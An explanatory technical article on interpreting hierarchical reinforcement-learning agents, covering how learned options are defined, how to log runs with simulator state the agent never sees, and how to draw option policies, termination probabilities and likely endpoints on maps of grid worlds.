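# Interpreting hierarchical reinforcement-learning agents by visualising their learned options

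## What an option is and what a picture of one can show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent's decisions into levels. An upper level, the controller, picks from a set of behaviours called options, which each last many steps, and a lower level carries out the chosen option one action at a time. A programmer can write the options by hand, but in much current research the agent learns them itself, so nobody knows beforehand what, say, option 3 is for. One way to find out is to run the agent and mark on a map of its environment where option 3 was active.

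### The agent and its environment

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the example of a robot finding its way around a large office building. At each time step the environment is in some state, here the robot's true position, and the agent takes an action, such as moving to the next hallway intersection. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward, perhaps 1 for arriving at the right office and 0 for everything else. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

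The agent learns by adjusting its policy to maximise the expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and r₂ the one after it. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. When the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

Unlike the agent described so far, the office robot does not know which state it is in. Its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, and it may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, without knowing which. Under this condition, called partial observability, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but does not fully reveal it. An agent that chooses each action from its latest observation alone must behave identically in every place that looks the same. Kaelbling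 and colleagues explain that, to do better, it needs a memory of past actions and observations. They condense that memory into a belief state, a probability for each state the world might be in, which the agent updates after every step. Neural-network agents often use a recurrent network, whose internal values carry over from one step to the next. With either kind of memory, what the agent does at a given spot can depend on how it got there, which complicates any figure drawn over the true map.

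### The three parts of an option

The standard definition of an option comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option o is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- The initiation set I is the set of states in which the option may start.
- The policy π gives the probability of each primitive action (a single one-step action, such as "move left") while the option is running.
- The termination function β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

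One example is an option for opening a door. Its initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its termination function ends the option when the door is open. A primitive action is also an option, with a termination probability β of 1 in every state, so it always lasts exactly one step. The controller is a policy over options, μ(o | s), which gives the probability of starting option o in state s.

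Working systems often simplify the triple. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, notes that researchers commonly let every option start anywhere and sometimes replace the termination function with a fixed number of steps. Option-critic, a widely used method that learns the option policies, termination functions and controller together from the task's reward, has no initiation sets. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup, 2016) calls the assumption that all options apply everywhere perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of the work. The numbered list of options is also a simplification, since in some agents the controller passes a vector of numbers, called a latent goal, to a single lower-level policy that takes it as input.

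### One episode in four rooms

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the framework with a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells. The primitive actions are up, down, left and right. Each moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Every room has two hand-written options, one for each exit, for a total of eight. An option can start anywhere in its room or in the room's non-target hallway cell. Its termination probability β is 0 inside the room and 1 outside it, including in the hallway cells.

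Suppose the agent starts in the upper-left corner and the goal is the hallway between the two right-hand rooms. An episode, meaning one run from start to finish, might go like this:

1. Two options are available, one for the east exit and one for the south exit. The controller picks the east one.
2. The option's policy selects "right". The agent slips and moves down. It is still inside the room, so β is 0 and the option carries on, selecting its next action from the new cell.
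3. Some steps later the agent reaches the east hallway. Here β is 1 and the option stops.
4. The controller chooses again. From this cell it could send the agent back through the first room to the south exit, or onward through the upper-right room to that room's southern exit. It picks the second course.
5. The new option runs until the agent reaches the goal. The episode ends, and the option with it.

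The controller has made two decisions, no matter how many primitive actions the trip took. Each part of the trip between one decision and the next is a segment, which is the natural unit to colour on a map.

A path on such a map can end somewhere the option's policy steers away from. While crossing the first room, the agent could have slipped into the south hallway by accident, and the option would have stopped there too, because β is 1 in every hallway cell. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting one down may call for different actions in the same state. A single arrow per cell therefore cannot describe a hierarchical agent, and each arrow must be labelled with the option that was running.

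### Three questions a viewer may ask

What an option does depends on its policy and on how the environment responds. Paths on a map show this fairly directly, at least for the places where the option ran. They are a poorer guide to what training rewarded the option for. Some methods give each option its own reward, such as one point for reaching a particular doorway, so an analyst can compare the intended aim with the path. Basic option-critic has no such separate aims, since all of its options learn from the task's reward.

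An option's initiation set determines where it may start, but where it does start also depends on the controller and on which states the agent reaches. If an agent has no initiation sets, the starting points in a figure therefore give no information about any limit built into the option. Klissarov and colleagues describe two common shortcuts for stopping. One ends every option after H steps, and the other stops it with a constant probability of 1/H at each step, which gives the same average length. Neither depends on where the agent is. Yet an option that always starts from the same door and runs for exactly 20 steps may well end in the same corner every time, and on a map that corner would look like a learned destination. The analyst therefore has to know which stopping rule the agent used before interpreting a cluster of end points.

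**Why did the controller choose this option here?** The answer depends on μ and, in many agents, on the estimates behind μ of the return the agent can expect from starting each option now. A map coloured by option shows the choices but not these estimates. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that hierarchy in general lets a reader identify the active skill without showing how it was selected.

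In one version of their own system, NEXUS, a short list of readable rules replaces the learned controller. They tested it on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers while its oxygen runs down. The first rule sends the submarine to the surface if oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers, so an observer who sees it rise can trace the choice to that rule. In another version, several rules may hold at once, and the system then uses learned estimates to choose among the skills those rules permit. Emunds and colleagues grant that this final choice is only partially interpretable. In both versions a neural network still executes each skill, and the team does not claim that this part is transparent.

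### Whether hierarchy makes an agent easier to understand

Researchers hope that a hierarchical agent is easier to understand than a flat one, which chooses only among primitive actions. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a navigating robot. The forces applied at its joints mean little to an observer, but a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" is easy to follow, and a person could correct the robot at that level.

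The argument rests on two claims. The first is that the observer has fewer decisions to follow, since hundreds of primitive steps may reduce to a handful of choices among options. This is true of any agent whose options last a long time. The second is that each of those choices has a name a person would recognise, which needs separate support. Before making their argument, Klissarov and colleagues caution that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour.

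On Seaquest, Emunds and colleagues found the upper-level rules of NEXUS simpler than the rules of NUDGE, an agent that applies logical rules directly to primitive actions. NUDGE needed 16 rules containing 46 conditions, and checked 23.56 conditions per decision on average. The fully rule-based NEXUS controller needed 4 rules containing 4 conditions, and checked 3 per decision on average. The comparison somewhat overstates how much hierarchy simplifies the agent, because it leaves out the neural networks that execute the skills. NEXUS also selects a skill afresh at every time step, so hierarchy simplifies each decision without reducing the number of decisions. Emunds and colleagues left a user study for later work, so it is untested whether people understand the agent better as a result.

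More important, NEXUS has nameable skills because its designers named them and defined a separate reward for each, with the help of a large language model and the game's manual. The main objection to the argument for hierarchy applies to agents that learn their options from the task's reward alone. If two sets of options earn the same return (the sum of rewards), an algorithm that maximises return has no reason to prefer the set a person could describe.

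There may be no reason for an agent to keep options at all. Sutton and colleagues observe that an agent can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions. Long options are therefore convenient for learning and planning, but the best policy never requires them. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) shows that option-critic's learning rule only ever raises β, the probability of stopping an option. The rule adjusts β according to the difference between the estimated return of the current option and that of the best available option, and this difference is never positive. If the controller and the stopping test use the same estimates, the agent eventually stops every option after a single step, which is one of several ways options can become degenerate.

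The paper on *LISA* (2022), a method that learns skills with the help of language, warns that options from earlier methods might lack diversity and might not correspond to any concrete or interpretable skill. In 2026, Emunds and colleagues still describe options learned without guidance as often entangled or overlapping in their goals.

Klissarov and colleagues, however, write that in option-critic research interpretability "naturally emerges" from learning on the task's reward. They cite experiments in which the termination function picked out bottlenecks, doorway-like states that an agent must pass through to reach a new region. They also report that option-critic agents tend towards options lasting one step, or towards using a single option throughout. These findings are compatible. A doorway is a landmark to a person and also a place where the best action often changes, so a method that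 follows reward can find it even if it isn't designed to detect doorways. An analyst has to check how often landmarks and changes in the best action coincide in each agent.

### Explaining by structure and explaining by picture

Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods by what they explain and how, and puts hierarchical policies and visual analysis in separate classes. A hierarchical policy counts as an explanation when its form is understandable in itself. Saulières lists 20 works of this kind, only 12 of which aim at interpretability, and notes that the hierarchical approach arose to improve performance and generalisation. People supply the meaning in several of the 12. Four attach symbolic labels or plain-language descriptions to the policies, and three more use a planner to build the upper level from symbolic actions.

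Visual analysis methods extract information from an agent, during or after training, and display it to a user. They include interactive tools for inspecting a policy, maps of a network's internal representations, and plots of measurements such as the agent's confidence in its actions. Saulières identifies four ways of explaining a policy, of which visual analysis is the least studied, with ten works.

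A figure showing where option 3 was active is visual analysis, even though the agent has a hierarchical policy. A reader can look up what an option was meant to do if the hierarchy is labelled, but if it is learned and unlabelled, whoever looks at the figure has to supply the label. A label such as "goes to the east door" is then a hypothesis about option 3 that further runs of the agent may contradict.

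## Recording a run, including simulator state the agent never sees

An analyst needs the agent's position and active option at each step to draw where option 3 was active or to test whether it goes to the east door. The position comes from the simulator, and the option comes from the agent's code. A training log that stores only each episode's total reward contains neither, so the analyst usually has to run the trained agent again and record both.

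### What to write down at each step

The format below suits most option agents. It has one row for each primitive action.

| Field | What to record | What needs it later |
|---|---|---|
| Episode and step | Episode number, agent step, simulator time | The order of points on a path; the time axis of a timeline |
| True position and heading | Coordinates, facing direction, floor or level | Trajectory plots |
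| Observation | Exactly what the agent received | Pictures placed beside a timeline; checks on what the agent could see |
| Active option | Its number, or the latent goal | The colour of each segment |
| New controller decision | Yes or no | Segment boundaries; counts of how often the controller chose each option |
| Primitive action | The action sent to the environment | Arrows on a map; action counts for each option |
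| Termination probability | β for the option that was running | Maps of where an option tends to stop |
| Reward | The task's reward and, separately, any reward specific to the option | Average reward per option |
| Seeds and versions | Every random seed, the simulator version, the saved network | Replaying an episode to test a reading |

Each row pairs the state before the action with the option that chose the action. The reward and β belong to the state the action led to, because the stopping test happens on arrival. The row stores β for the option that chose the action, not for any option the controller switches to afterwards.

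The column for new decisions is necessary because the controller can choose the same option twice in a row, which leaves the option number unchanged. Without the column, two segments of ten steps would look like one segment of twenty.

Some agents require additions to the log. *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues, 2021) describes MODAC, an agent whose controller can pick a primitive action instead of an option, so the option column needs a value for "none". The controller also receives an encoding of the current task, which the options do not see. If the analyst leaves this encoding out of the log, different choices from the same position may look arbitrary when the agent was heading for different goals. For an agent with a recurrent network, the log should also include the network's internal state, or enough information to replay the episode from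 its first step.

A log needs more than one time column because the agent and the simulator often run at different rates. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), the simulator produced 60 frames per second, but the agents saw only every fourth frame. Each action was applied for four frames, and the rewards from those frames were summed. An option lasting 30 agent steps would therefore last 120 frames, or two seconds, and a reader could misjudge a duration by a factor of four if its unit were missing.

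The agent's step count and the game's clock can also diverge irregularly. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turns NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game played on a grid, into a test environment for learning agents. Walking into a wall or opening a menu uses an agent step without advancing the game's clock, while a single "move far" action keeps the hero moving until something gets in the way.

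Observations take up nearly all the space in a recording. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels occupies about 21 kilobytes, so a three-minute episode at 15 images per second takes about 57 megabytes before compression. If the simulator reproduces an episode exactly, an analyst can save only the seeds and actions and regenerate the images later.

### Where the true state comes from

Privileged simulator state is information that the analyst records from the simulator but the agent never receives. Which quantities are privileged depends on the environment. In the island world of *Is this machine playing?* (2026), for example, every observation includes the agent's exact position and viewing direction, so a plot of its path uses no privileged state.

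DeepMind Lab, a platform of first-person 3D mazes and puzzles, is a more typical case for this kind of figure. In *DeepMind Lab*, Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) explain that the user chooses which observations to receive when starting the environment. The standard observations are the reward, the image from the agent's viewpoint (optionally with depth) and the agent's velocities. They don't include position, but level designers can add custom observations in a script.

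Google DeepMind's *Releases*, the platform's change log, mentions two useful sources for such a script. The function `playerInfo` supplies the player's position, eye position and a flag for whether the player teleported in the current frame. That flag shows where to break the line of a path, which would otherwise run straight through the walls between two distant points. The debugging observation `DEBUG.CAMERA_INTERLEAVED.TOP_DOWN` gives a view of the level from above, which can serve as the map's background. For a quick look at these values, Google DeepMind's *DeepMind Lab*, the project's introductory page, describes a command-line flag that prints any exposed observation at every step.

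In DeepMind Lab's fixed mazes, the analyst can use one background image for every episode. Other levels generate a new maze each time, so the analyst has to save a map with each episode. *DM Lab*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for a tool that connects the platform to current software, warns that the build system is broken and that installation from source is not expected to work.

In NetHack, however, position is not privileged, because the default observation includes a vector of 25 statistics, among them the hero's x and y coordinates, the game time and the dungeon level. The log needs the level as well as the coordinates, since the same x and y recur on every level. The default observation omits the unexplored part of the map and anything happening out of sight.

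Küttler and colleagues built the NetHack Learning Environment in two layers. The lower layer gives access to many of the game's internals, including the current random seeds, and the upper layer passes only some of this to the agent. The ICLR blog post *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* argues that the limits on observations and actions prevent agents from accessing much of the game's complexity. An analyst who wants the hidden map should therefore look in the lower layer.

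Several other simulators make the separation explicit. Griddly's *Observation Spaces* describes separate observers for the player and for the whole environment. *Observation*, from the documentation for the robotics simulator ManiSkill, distinguishes privileged state from sensor data, but also describes a mode that returns both. That mode is convenient for logging, but makes it easy to give the agent privileged state by mistake.

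### Recording it without showing it to the agent

Analysts usually record a run with an environment wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and the simulator. The agent calls the wrapper's `step()` function with an action, the wrapper forwards the action to the simulator, and the result comes back through the wrapper. A logging wrapper requests all the observations the analyst wants, writes them to a file, and returns to the agent only those it was trained on. The agent's code writes its option, β and controller decisions to a second file, and the analyst joins the two files by episode and step number.

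Some wrappers change the observation. One in the Farama Foundation's *Observation Wrappers* adds the current time step number, which is useful for some agents but would be a leak if the logging code added it. The same can happen in MiniHack, a toolkit for building small tasks out of NetHack. MiniHack's *Observation Spaces* explains that the character's position is in the same vector as its health and other attributes. Requesting that vector for the log would give all of them to an agent that trained without it, unless the wrapper removes the vector from the observation.

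A simple check for leaks compares runs with logging on and off:

1. Run the agent twice with logging off, fixing the seeds for the environment, the choice of options and the choice of actions. If the two runs differ, something else is random, such as the order in which parallel processes finish, and the check cannot work until that is fixed.
2. Run the agent again with the same seeds and logging on.
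3. Compare the network's inputs, options, actions and rewards step by step. They should be identical, and the first difference shows where to look for a fault.

The runs with logging off still have to save these few values on the agent's side so that the runs can be compared. A difference may mean that the agent saw something it shouldn't have, but it can have other causes. The logging code may have drawn a number from a random generator it shares with the agent, which changes every later choice. Requesting one observation may also alter another. Until December 2020, requesting any image observation in DeepMind Lab wiped out the angular velocity reading, according to its change log.

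Identical runs do not rule out a leak that exists even with logging off, for instance if the agent's input already included true position. To check for this, the analyst can use a separate random generator to replace the position with random numbers at the point where it leaves the simulator. If the agent's actions change, position is reaching the network by some route. The test covers only what the agent receives while running. If a designer used true position to calculate an option's reward during training, the option will reflect it even though the network never received it as input.

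### How a repeated observation shifts the labels

Even with no leak, a log can assign steps to the wrong option. The wrapper and example trace published in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) show how easily this happens. The paper's method, SOL, trains option agents on billions of frames. Its controller picks an option and the number of steps to run it, and one neural network computes both the controller's decisions and the options' actions. Each observation therefore carries a label specifying which policy the network should compute.

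A controller decision sends no action to the environment, so the state stays the same. The wrapper returns the previous observation a second time, now labelled with the chosen option. The first seven rows of the trace look like this, with a last column worked out from the wrapper's pseudocode:

| Row | State | Policy acting | What it does | Label that `step()` returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ | Controller | Picks option 1 for 4 steps | Option 1 |
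| 2 | s₁ | Option 1 | Action a₁ | Option 1 |
| 3 | s₂ | Option 1 | Action a₂ | Option 1 |
| 4 | s₃ | Option 1 | Action a₃ | Option 1 |
| 5 | s₄ | Option 1 | Action a₄ | Controller |
| 6 | s₅ | Controller | Picks option 3 for 32 steps | Option 3 |
| 7 | s₅ | Option 3 | Action a₅ | Option 3 |

The returned label names the policy that will act next. Suppose a logger stores it beside the action just taken, and the analyst deletes every row labelled "controller" to keep only real moves. This deletes a₄, option 1's last move, and keeps row 1, in which the agent did not move. Option 1 still appears to last four steps, so counting option lengths would not reveal the mistake, but its recorded states are s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃ instead of s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄.

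In a large 3D maze, an error of one step may be only a pixel or two on the map. In a grid world, it can move an option's apparent end from a doorway to the cell before it. The error is worst for options that last a single step, which SOL allows, because the faulty log then loses every real move and keeps only the controller's decisions.

Another mistake is to match positions from the simulator with labels from the agent by row number. The full trace has ten rows, of which seven are environment actions and three are controller decisions. The labels would therefore lag by one more step after each decision, reaching three steps after the third.

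To avoid both mistakes, the logger should read the label on an observation before the network acts on it, and store that label with the resulting action. It should count environment actions separately and copy each controller decision into the row of the next action before dropping the controller's row. Two tests can check the log. The number of rows should equal the number of actions the simulator received, and the option running after each decision should be the one the controller chose. The published trace fails the second test in its last row, where the controller picks option 2 but the label is option 3, probably a misprint.

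The reward and termination columns also need care. When the controller chooses an option, the wrapper returns a placeholder reward of 42, which the training code later replaces with the sum of the task rewards earned while that option ran. An analyst who added up the raw values would credit the agent with 126 extra points for the trace's three decisions. In the other rows, the wrapper returns the option's own reward, such as the change in the agent's health, so the task reward needs a separate column.

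"Termination" in the trace means the end of an episode. Option 3 was due to run for 32 steps, but the episode ended after two, so the next state, s₇, belongs to a new episode. A line joining s₆ to s₇ would show a move the agent never made. SOL has no learned β to record because its options stop when their allotted steps run out. The chosen length and the number of steps completed are useful to record instead.

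### From world coordinates to pixels

To draw a path over a top-down image, the analyst has to convert the simulator's coordinates into pixels. Some simulators come with code for this. For example, AI Habitat's *Habitat Lab TopdownMap Visualization Examples* has functions that draw a navigation episode from above. Otherwise, the calculation is short, though analysts often make mistakes with the vertical axis.

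Take an invented level that runs from x = 100 in the west to x = 1,300 in the east, and from y = 200 in the south to y = 1,000 in the north. An image of exactly this area is 600 pixels wide and 400 high, so one world unit is half a pixel in both directions. World coordinates here increase towards the north, but most image software numbers rows from the top down. The conversion is therefore:

- column = (x − 100) × 0.5
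- row = (1,000 − y) × 0.5

An agent at x = 400, y = 900 is near the northern edge. Its column is 300 × 0.5 = 150 and its row is 100 × 0.5 = 50, which correctly places it near the top of the image. Without the flip, its row would be (900 − 200) × 0.5 = 350, and it would appear near the southern edge. In a maze whose northern and southern halves look alike, the mirrored path might seem plausible.

Headings need the same correction. If the simulator measures the angle θ anticlockwise from east, a one-pixel arrow on the image extends cos θ pixels to the right and −sin θ pixels down. For an agent facing north, θ is 90°, so the arrow extends 0 pixels to the right and −1 pixels down, which is one pixel up.

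These formulas assume a camera that looks straight down without perspective. It's worth testing them on at least three landmarks that do not lie on one line, such as room corners with known coordinates. In DeepMind Lab's text-based levels, the letter P marks each place where the player can start, so the first position in each episode provides another test.

The right formula also depends on the simulator and its version. NetHack's map is an array of 21 rows and 79 columns in which y increases downwards, so the hero's position needs no flip. The program does have to look up row y before column x. In May 2018, DeepMind Lab moved the origin of its custom camera view from the bottom left to the top left, so code that flipped the old image correctly would turn the new one upside down. In October 2019, an update shifted the mazes of some levels by 100 units. In the invented level, that shift would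 be 50 pixels, so a path recorded in one version could run through the walls on a map from the other.

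## Drawing a whole option in a small world

A log covers only the places the agent visited while an option was running. In a grid world with a hundred or so cells, an analyst can look up what the option would do in every cell, including those it never reached. The results fit on three maps: arrows for the option's policy, a heat map for its termination function β, and a map of where the option may start or where the agent favours it.

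### Making the three maps

1. **List the states.** If the option's policy depends only on position, the list is simply the free cells. If the policy also depends on a heading or on whether the agent holds a key, each combination counts as a separate state.
2. **Look up the option's values in each state.** Some agents store them in a table. For a neural network, the analyst puts the simulator in the state, passes the resulting observation through the network, and reads off the action probabilities and β without taking a step.
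3. **Draw the arrows.** Each option gets its own panel, with an arrow in each cell for the most probable action.
4. **Colour the cells by β.** All panels should use the same scale from 0 to 1, and walls should have a colour that is not on the scale.
5. **Shade the cells where the option may start.** If every option can start everywhere, this map is uniform, and it is more useful to draw μ(o | s), the probability that the controller picks the option in each cell.

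A single arrow doesn't show how an option divides its probability among the actions. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) draws a cross in each cell, and the length of each beam gives the probability of moving in that direction. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) uses darker arrows for more likely actions and leaves out any action with a probability below 0.1. The cutoff reduces clutter, but an option that gives an omitted action a probability of 0.09 would still take it about once in eleven visits to the cell.

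Cells where the option has had no training can also mislead. In the four-rooms experiment of *The Option-Critic Architecture*, all weights started at zero, so until training changes them, the four actions in a cell are equally likely and β is 0.5. Code that plots the most probable action will usually break the tie by taking the first action on its list, so a whole block of untrained cells may show arrows pointing up. It's better to leave such cells blank. In a neural network, training in one cell changes the values in others, so the analyst has to find the untrained cells from visit counts in the log.

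### Working out where the option will end

An arrow describes one step and β describes one cell, so neither map shows directly where a run of the option will end. The analyst can calculate this from both together. Let W(f | s) be the probability that an option started in cell s ends in cell f, and let p(x | s) be the probability that its next action takes the agent from s to x. Then:

W(f | s) = Σₓ p(x | s) × [β(x) × 1(x = f) + (1 − β(x)) × W(f | x)]

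The term 1(x = f) equals 1 if x is the cell f and 0 otherwise. In words, the agent moves to x and either stops there or continues as if it had started from x.

Take an invented grid of six cells in which moves never slip and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | A: right; β = 0 | B: right; β = 0.5 | C: right; β = 1 |
| **Bottom** | D: up or right, ½ each; β = 0 | E: right ¾, down ¼; β = 0.2 | F: up; β = 0 |

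It is easiest to begin with the cells closest to C:

1. From C, the agent walks into the wall, is still in C, and stops there. From B and F, its first move takes it to C, where it stops.
2. From A, it moves to B. It stops there half the time and otherwise continues to C.
3. From E, it moves right to F three quarters of the time and then goes on to C. Otherwise it bumps into the lower wall and stays in E, where it stops with probability 0.2 or tries again. If x is the probability of ending in E, then x = ¼ × (0.2 + 0.8x), which gives x = 0.0625.
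4. From D, half the runs go up to A, and these split evenly between ending in B and ending in C. The other half go right to E. Of these, 0.2 stop on arrival and a further 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05 stop there later, so a quarter end in E and three quarters in C.

| Starting cell | Ends in B | Ends in C | Ends in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
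| E | 0 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.844 | 0.031 |

B would be half as bright as C on the heat map, but the option ends in C almost seven times as often. This is because β gives the chance of stopping once the agent has arrived, and the option reaches B much less often. A bright cell that the option never enters has no endings. A fourth map showing the probability that the option ends in each cell would therefore be useful. Veeriah and colleagues similarly circle the approximate destination of each of MODAC's options.

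For a larger grid, a computer can fill W with zeros and apply the equation repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. Slips add more possible endings. For example, a hallway option in the four rooms of Sutton and colleagues can end in either of its room's hallways. If it starts in the hallway it is not aiming for, it can also end in the neighbouring cell of the other room.

The calculation also depends on when the option first tests whether to stop. Under Sutton and colleagues' rule, used above, the option always takes at least one action. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) applies the test in the starting cell as well. An option started in B would then end there half the time, and one started in E would end there a quarter of the time. The average share of endings in C would fall from 84% to 73%, so a caption should state which rule was used.

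### The four-rooms figure in the option-critic paper

In 1999, Sutton and colleagues drew one hallway option as arrows, but they had written that option by hand and knew where it led. *The Option-Critic Architecture* mapped options that an agent had learned, and later papers on learned options included similar figures.

The agent had to reach a goal in the east doorway from a random starting cell. Each move failed with probability 1/3 and sent the agent to a random adjacent cell. The only reward was 1 at the goal. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved to a random place in the lower-right room. The option-critic agent then recovered faster than two flat agents, on average over 350 runs.

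The figure has one panel for each of the four options and shows only termination probabilities (β), without policy arrows. Lighter cells have a higher β and walls are darkest, so a cell where an option almost never stops looks similar to a wall. Bacon, Harb and Precup concluded that options were more likely to stop near doorways. They saw this as consistent with the intuition that doorways are good subgoals, and emphasised that they had not built this knowledge into the agent.

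The evidence for that conclusion is visual. The paper doesn't report how much higher β was near doorways. Comparing the average β in those cells with the average elsewhere would have shown this. The goal was also in a doorway for the first 1,000 episodes, so closeness to the goal might explain part of the pattern.

*When Do Options Help?* re-examined option-critic in the same world, a 13 × 13 grid with 104 free cells, and tested whether stopping options at the right places helps the agent. The paper compared the usual agent with one forced to stop its option after every step. With four options, as in the 2016 figure, the two agents' average times to reach the goal differed by no more than 5% in any of five versions of the environment. Learned stopping helped with two options and hurt with eight. Bright doorways on a termination map may therefore be a real feature of β even if stopping there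 doesn't improve the agent's performance.

The same paper also checked the policies, which the original figure left out. For a version of the task that penalises each move, it listed every action that brings the agent closer to the goal. Two actions qualify in 65 of the 103 non-goal cells. In a typical option, the preferred action was not on the list in about 59% of cells. Under the original reward, with a slightly different test, the preferred action was wrong in about 50%.

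They call this policy necrosis and trace it to the original settings, which multiply each learning signal by 250 before it reaches the policy. A single small success can push an action's probability above 0.999. The option then almost never tries another action in that cell, so it cannot correct a bad choice. Many arrows in such an option are close to arbitrary but look as definite as the rest, so a viewer may read a purpose into a run of arrows pointing west.

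An agent with eight such options can still perform well, because the options tend to be wrong in different places. All eight were wrong together in only 3.9% of cells. A map combining the options shows this by sorting the cells into three groups: those where every option is wrong, those where a correct option exists but the controller prefers a wrong one, and those where the controller prefers a correct one. The figure shows the agent whose maps were most typical of the 350 trained, chosen without considering performance, which is a good way to avoid showing only the best-looking run.

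### Concentrated and saturated termination maps

Harutyunyan and colleagues drew each option's policy and termination function to compare their own method, ACTC, with A2OC in four rooms. A2OC is a version of option-critic with a deliberation cost, a penalty for stopping an option, meant to keep options from shrinking to single steps. The agents received an overhead image of the maze, and the goal moved among eight locations every 20 episodes. The goal's location was an input to the estimates used to choose between options, but not to the options themselves.

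In the ACTC panels, β is high in a few small patches and low elsewhere. The A2OC panels tend towards a single value. If β is near 1 everywhere, the option stops after almost every step, and if it is near 0 everywhere, the option hardly ever stops. In both cases the termination function has saturated, and its map doesn't distinguish one place from another.

The formula for a fixed deliberation cost suggests why this happens. Option-critic's stopping rule depends on A, the estimated return of the current option minus that of choosing again. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) explains that, with a fixed cost η, training lowers β where A + η is positive and raises β where it is negative.

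Suppose the controller's best choice is worth 0.800, and the current option would take one step longer to reach the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the current option is worth 0.792, so A is −0.008. If η is 0.01, A + η is 0.002 and β falls. If η is 0.005, A + η is −0.003 and β rises. Many cells in a small maze have gaps of about this size, so a slight change in η could turn much of the map from bright to dark. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe A2OC as highly sensitive to the cost, and add that errors in the value estimates can by themselves make an option stop.

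ACTC trains the termination function on a different objective, called predictability, which does not involve the task's reward. The option policies still learn from that reward. The aim is for an option to end in as few places as possible, which means minimising the entropy of its final state:

H = −Σ P(f) log₂ P(f)

P(f) is the share of the option's runs that end in cell f, across all the places where the controller starts it. Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits. In the six-cell grid, with equally frequent starts and the stopping rule of Harutyunyan and colleagues, the shares are 0.729 for C, 0.208 for B and 0.0625 for E, and the entropy is 1.05 bits. Setting β to 0 in B and E would make every run end in C and reduce the entropy to 0.

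The entropy must be calculated over the endings from all starting cells combined. If β were 1 everywhere, each run would end in the cell where it began, so the starting cell would perfectly predict the ending. Across all the starting cells, however, the endings would be spread evenly over six cells, with an entropy of 2.58 bits. The objective therefore penalises options that always stop. It gives less protection against options that never stop, because P(f) is then zero everywhere and the formula also gives zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not see their algorithm collapse in this way, but they say that preventing it in general remains an open problem.

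During training, ACTC learns a model of where each option ends and uses it to adjust β. The entropy is 0 if an option always ends in the same cell, whichever cell that is, so the objective does not favour doorways. In a test on a very small environment, the algorithm usually made the option end in the state it visited most. A bright patch on an ACTC map is therefore good evidence that the option ends there, but weak evidence that the place matters to the task.

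The panels are examples, and Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that ACTC does not always settle on a single region. To test whether predictable endings are useful, they gave a planning algorithm the primitive actions plus various sets of four options and ran it for ten rounds. Sets with more predictable endings generally led to better plans. ACTC's learned options did about as well as the better sets built around random goals, while A2OC's were only slightly better than primitive actions alone.

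Long options can nevertheless perform badly. In four rooms, Ammoura and colleagues tested a method whose penalty depends on how long an option has lasted. Its options averaged 27 steps, but the agent needed 69 steps to reach the goal. Their own method bases the penalty on how much better the current option is than the best alternative. Its options averaged only 3 steps, and the agent reached the goal in 19. A mostly dark termination map therefore does not show that an agent is capable. They also caution that these results do not show that the options had specialised in meaningful ways.

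### Interest functions and the T-shaped maze

Like option-critic, ACTC has no initiation sets, which leaves nothing to draw on a start map. An initiation set is difficult to learn by the usual gradient methods because a state is either in it or not, and small adjustments are impossible. Klissarov and colleagues note that practical systems often replace the set with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. In the same spirit, Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020), in *Options of Interest*, introduced the interest function i(s, o), a learned number that is larger where option o is more suitable. It adjusts the controller's choice as follows:

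probability of starting o in s = i(s, o) μ(o | s) ÷ Σ i(s, o′) μ(o′ | s)

The sum runs over all options o′. Suppose the controller gives option 1 a probability of 0.2 and option 2 a probability of 0.8, and their interests in this cell are 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.18 and 0.24, so the agent starts option 1 with probability 0.43 and option 2 with probability 0.57. Option 1 is the less likely choice even though its interest is three times as high. A map of interest alone can therefore mislead readers about what the agent will do, so it should be shown with a map of the final probabilities.

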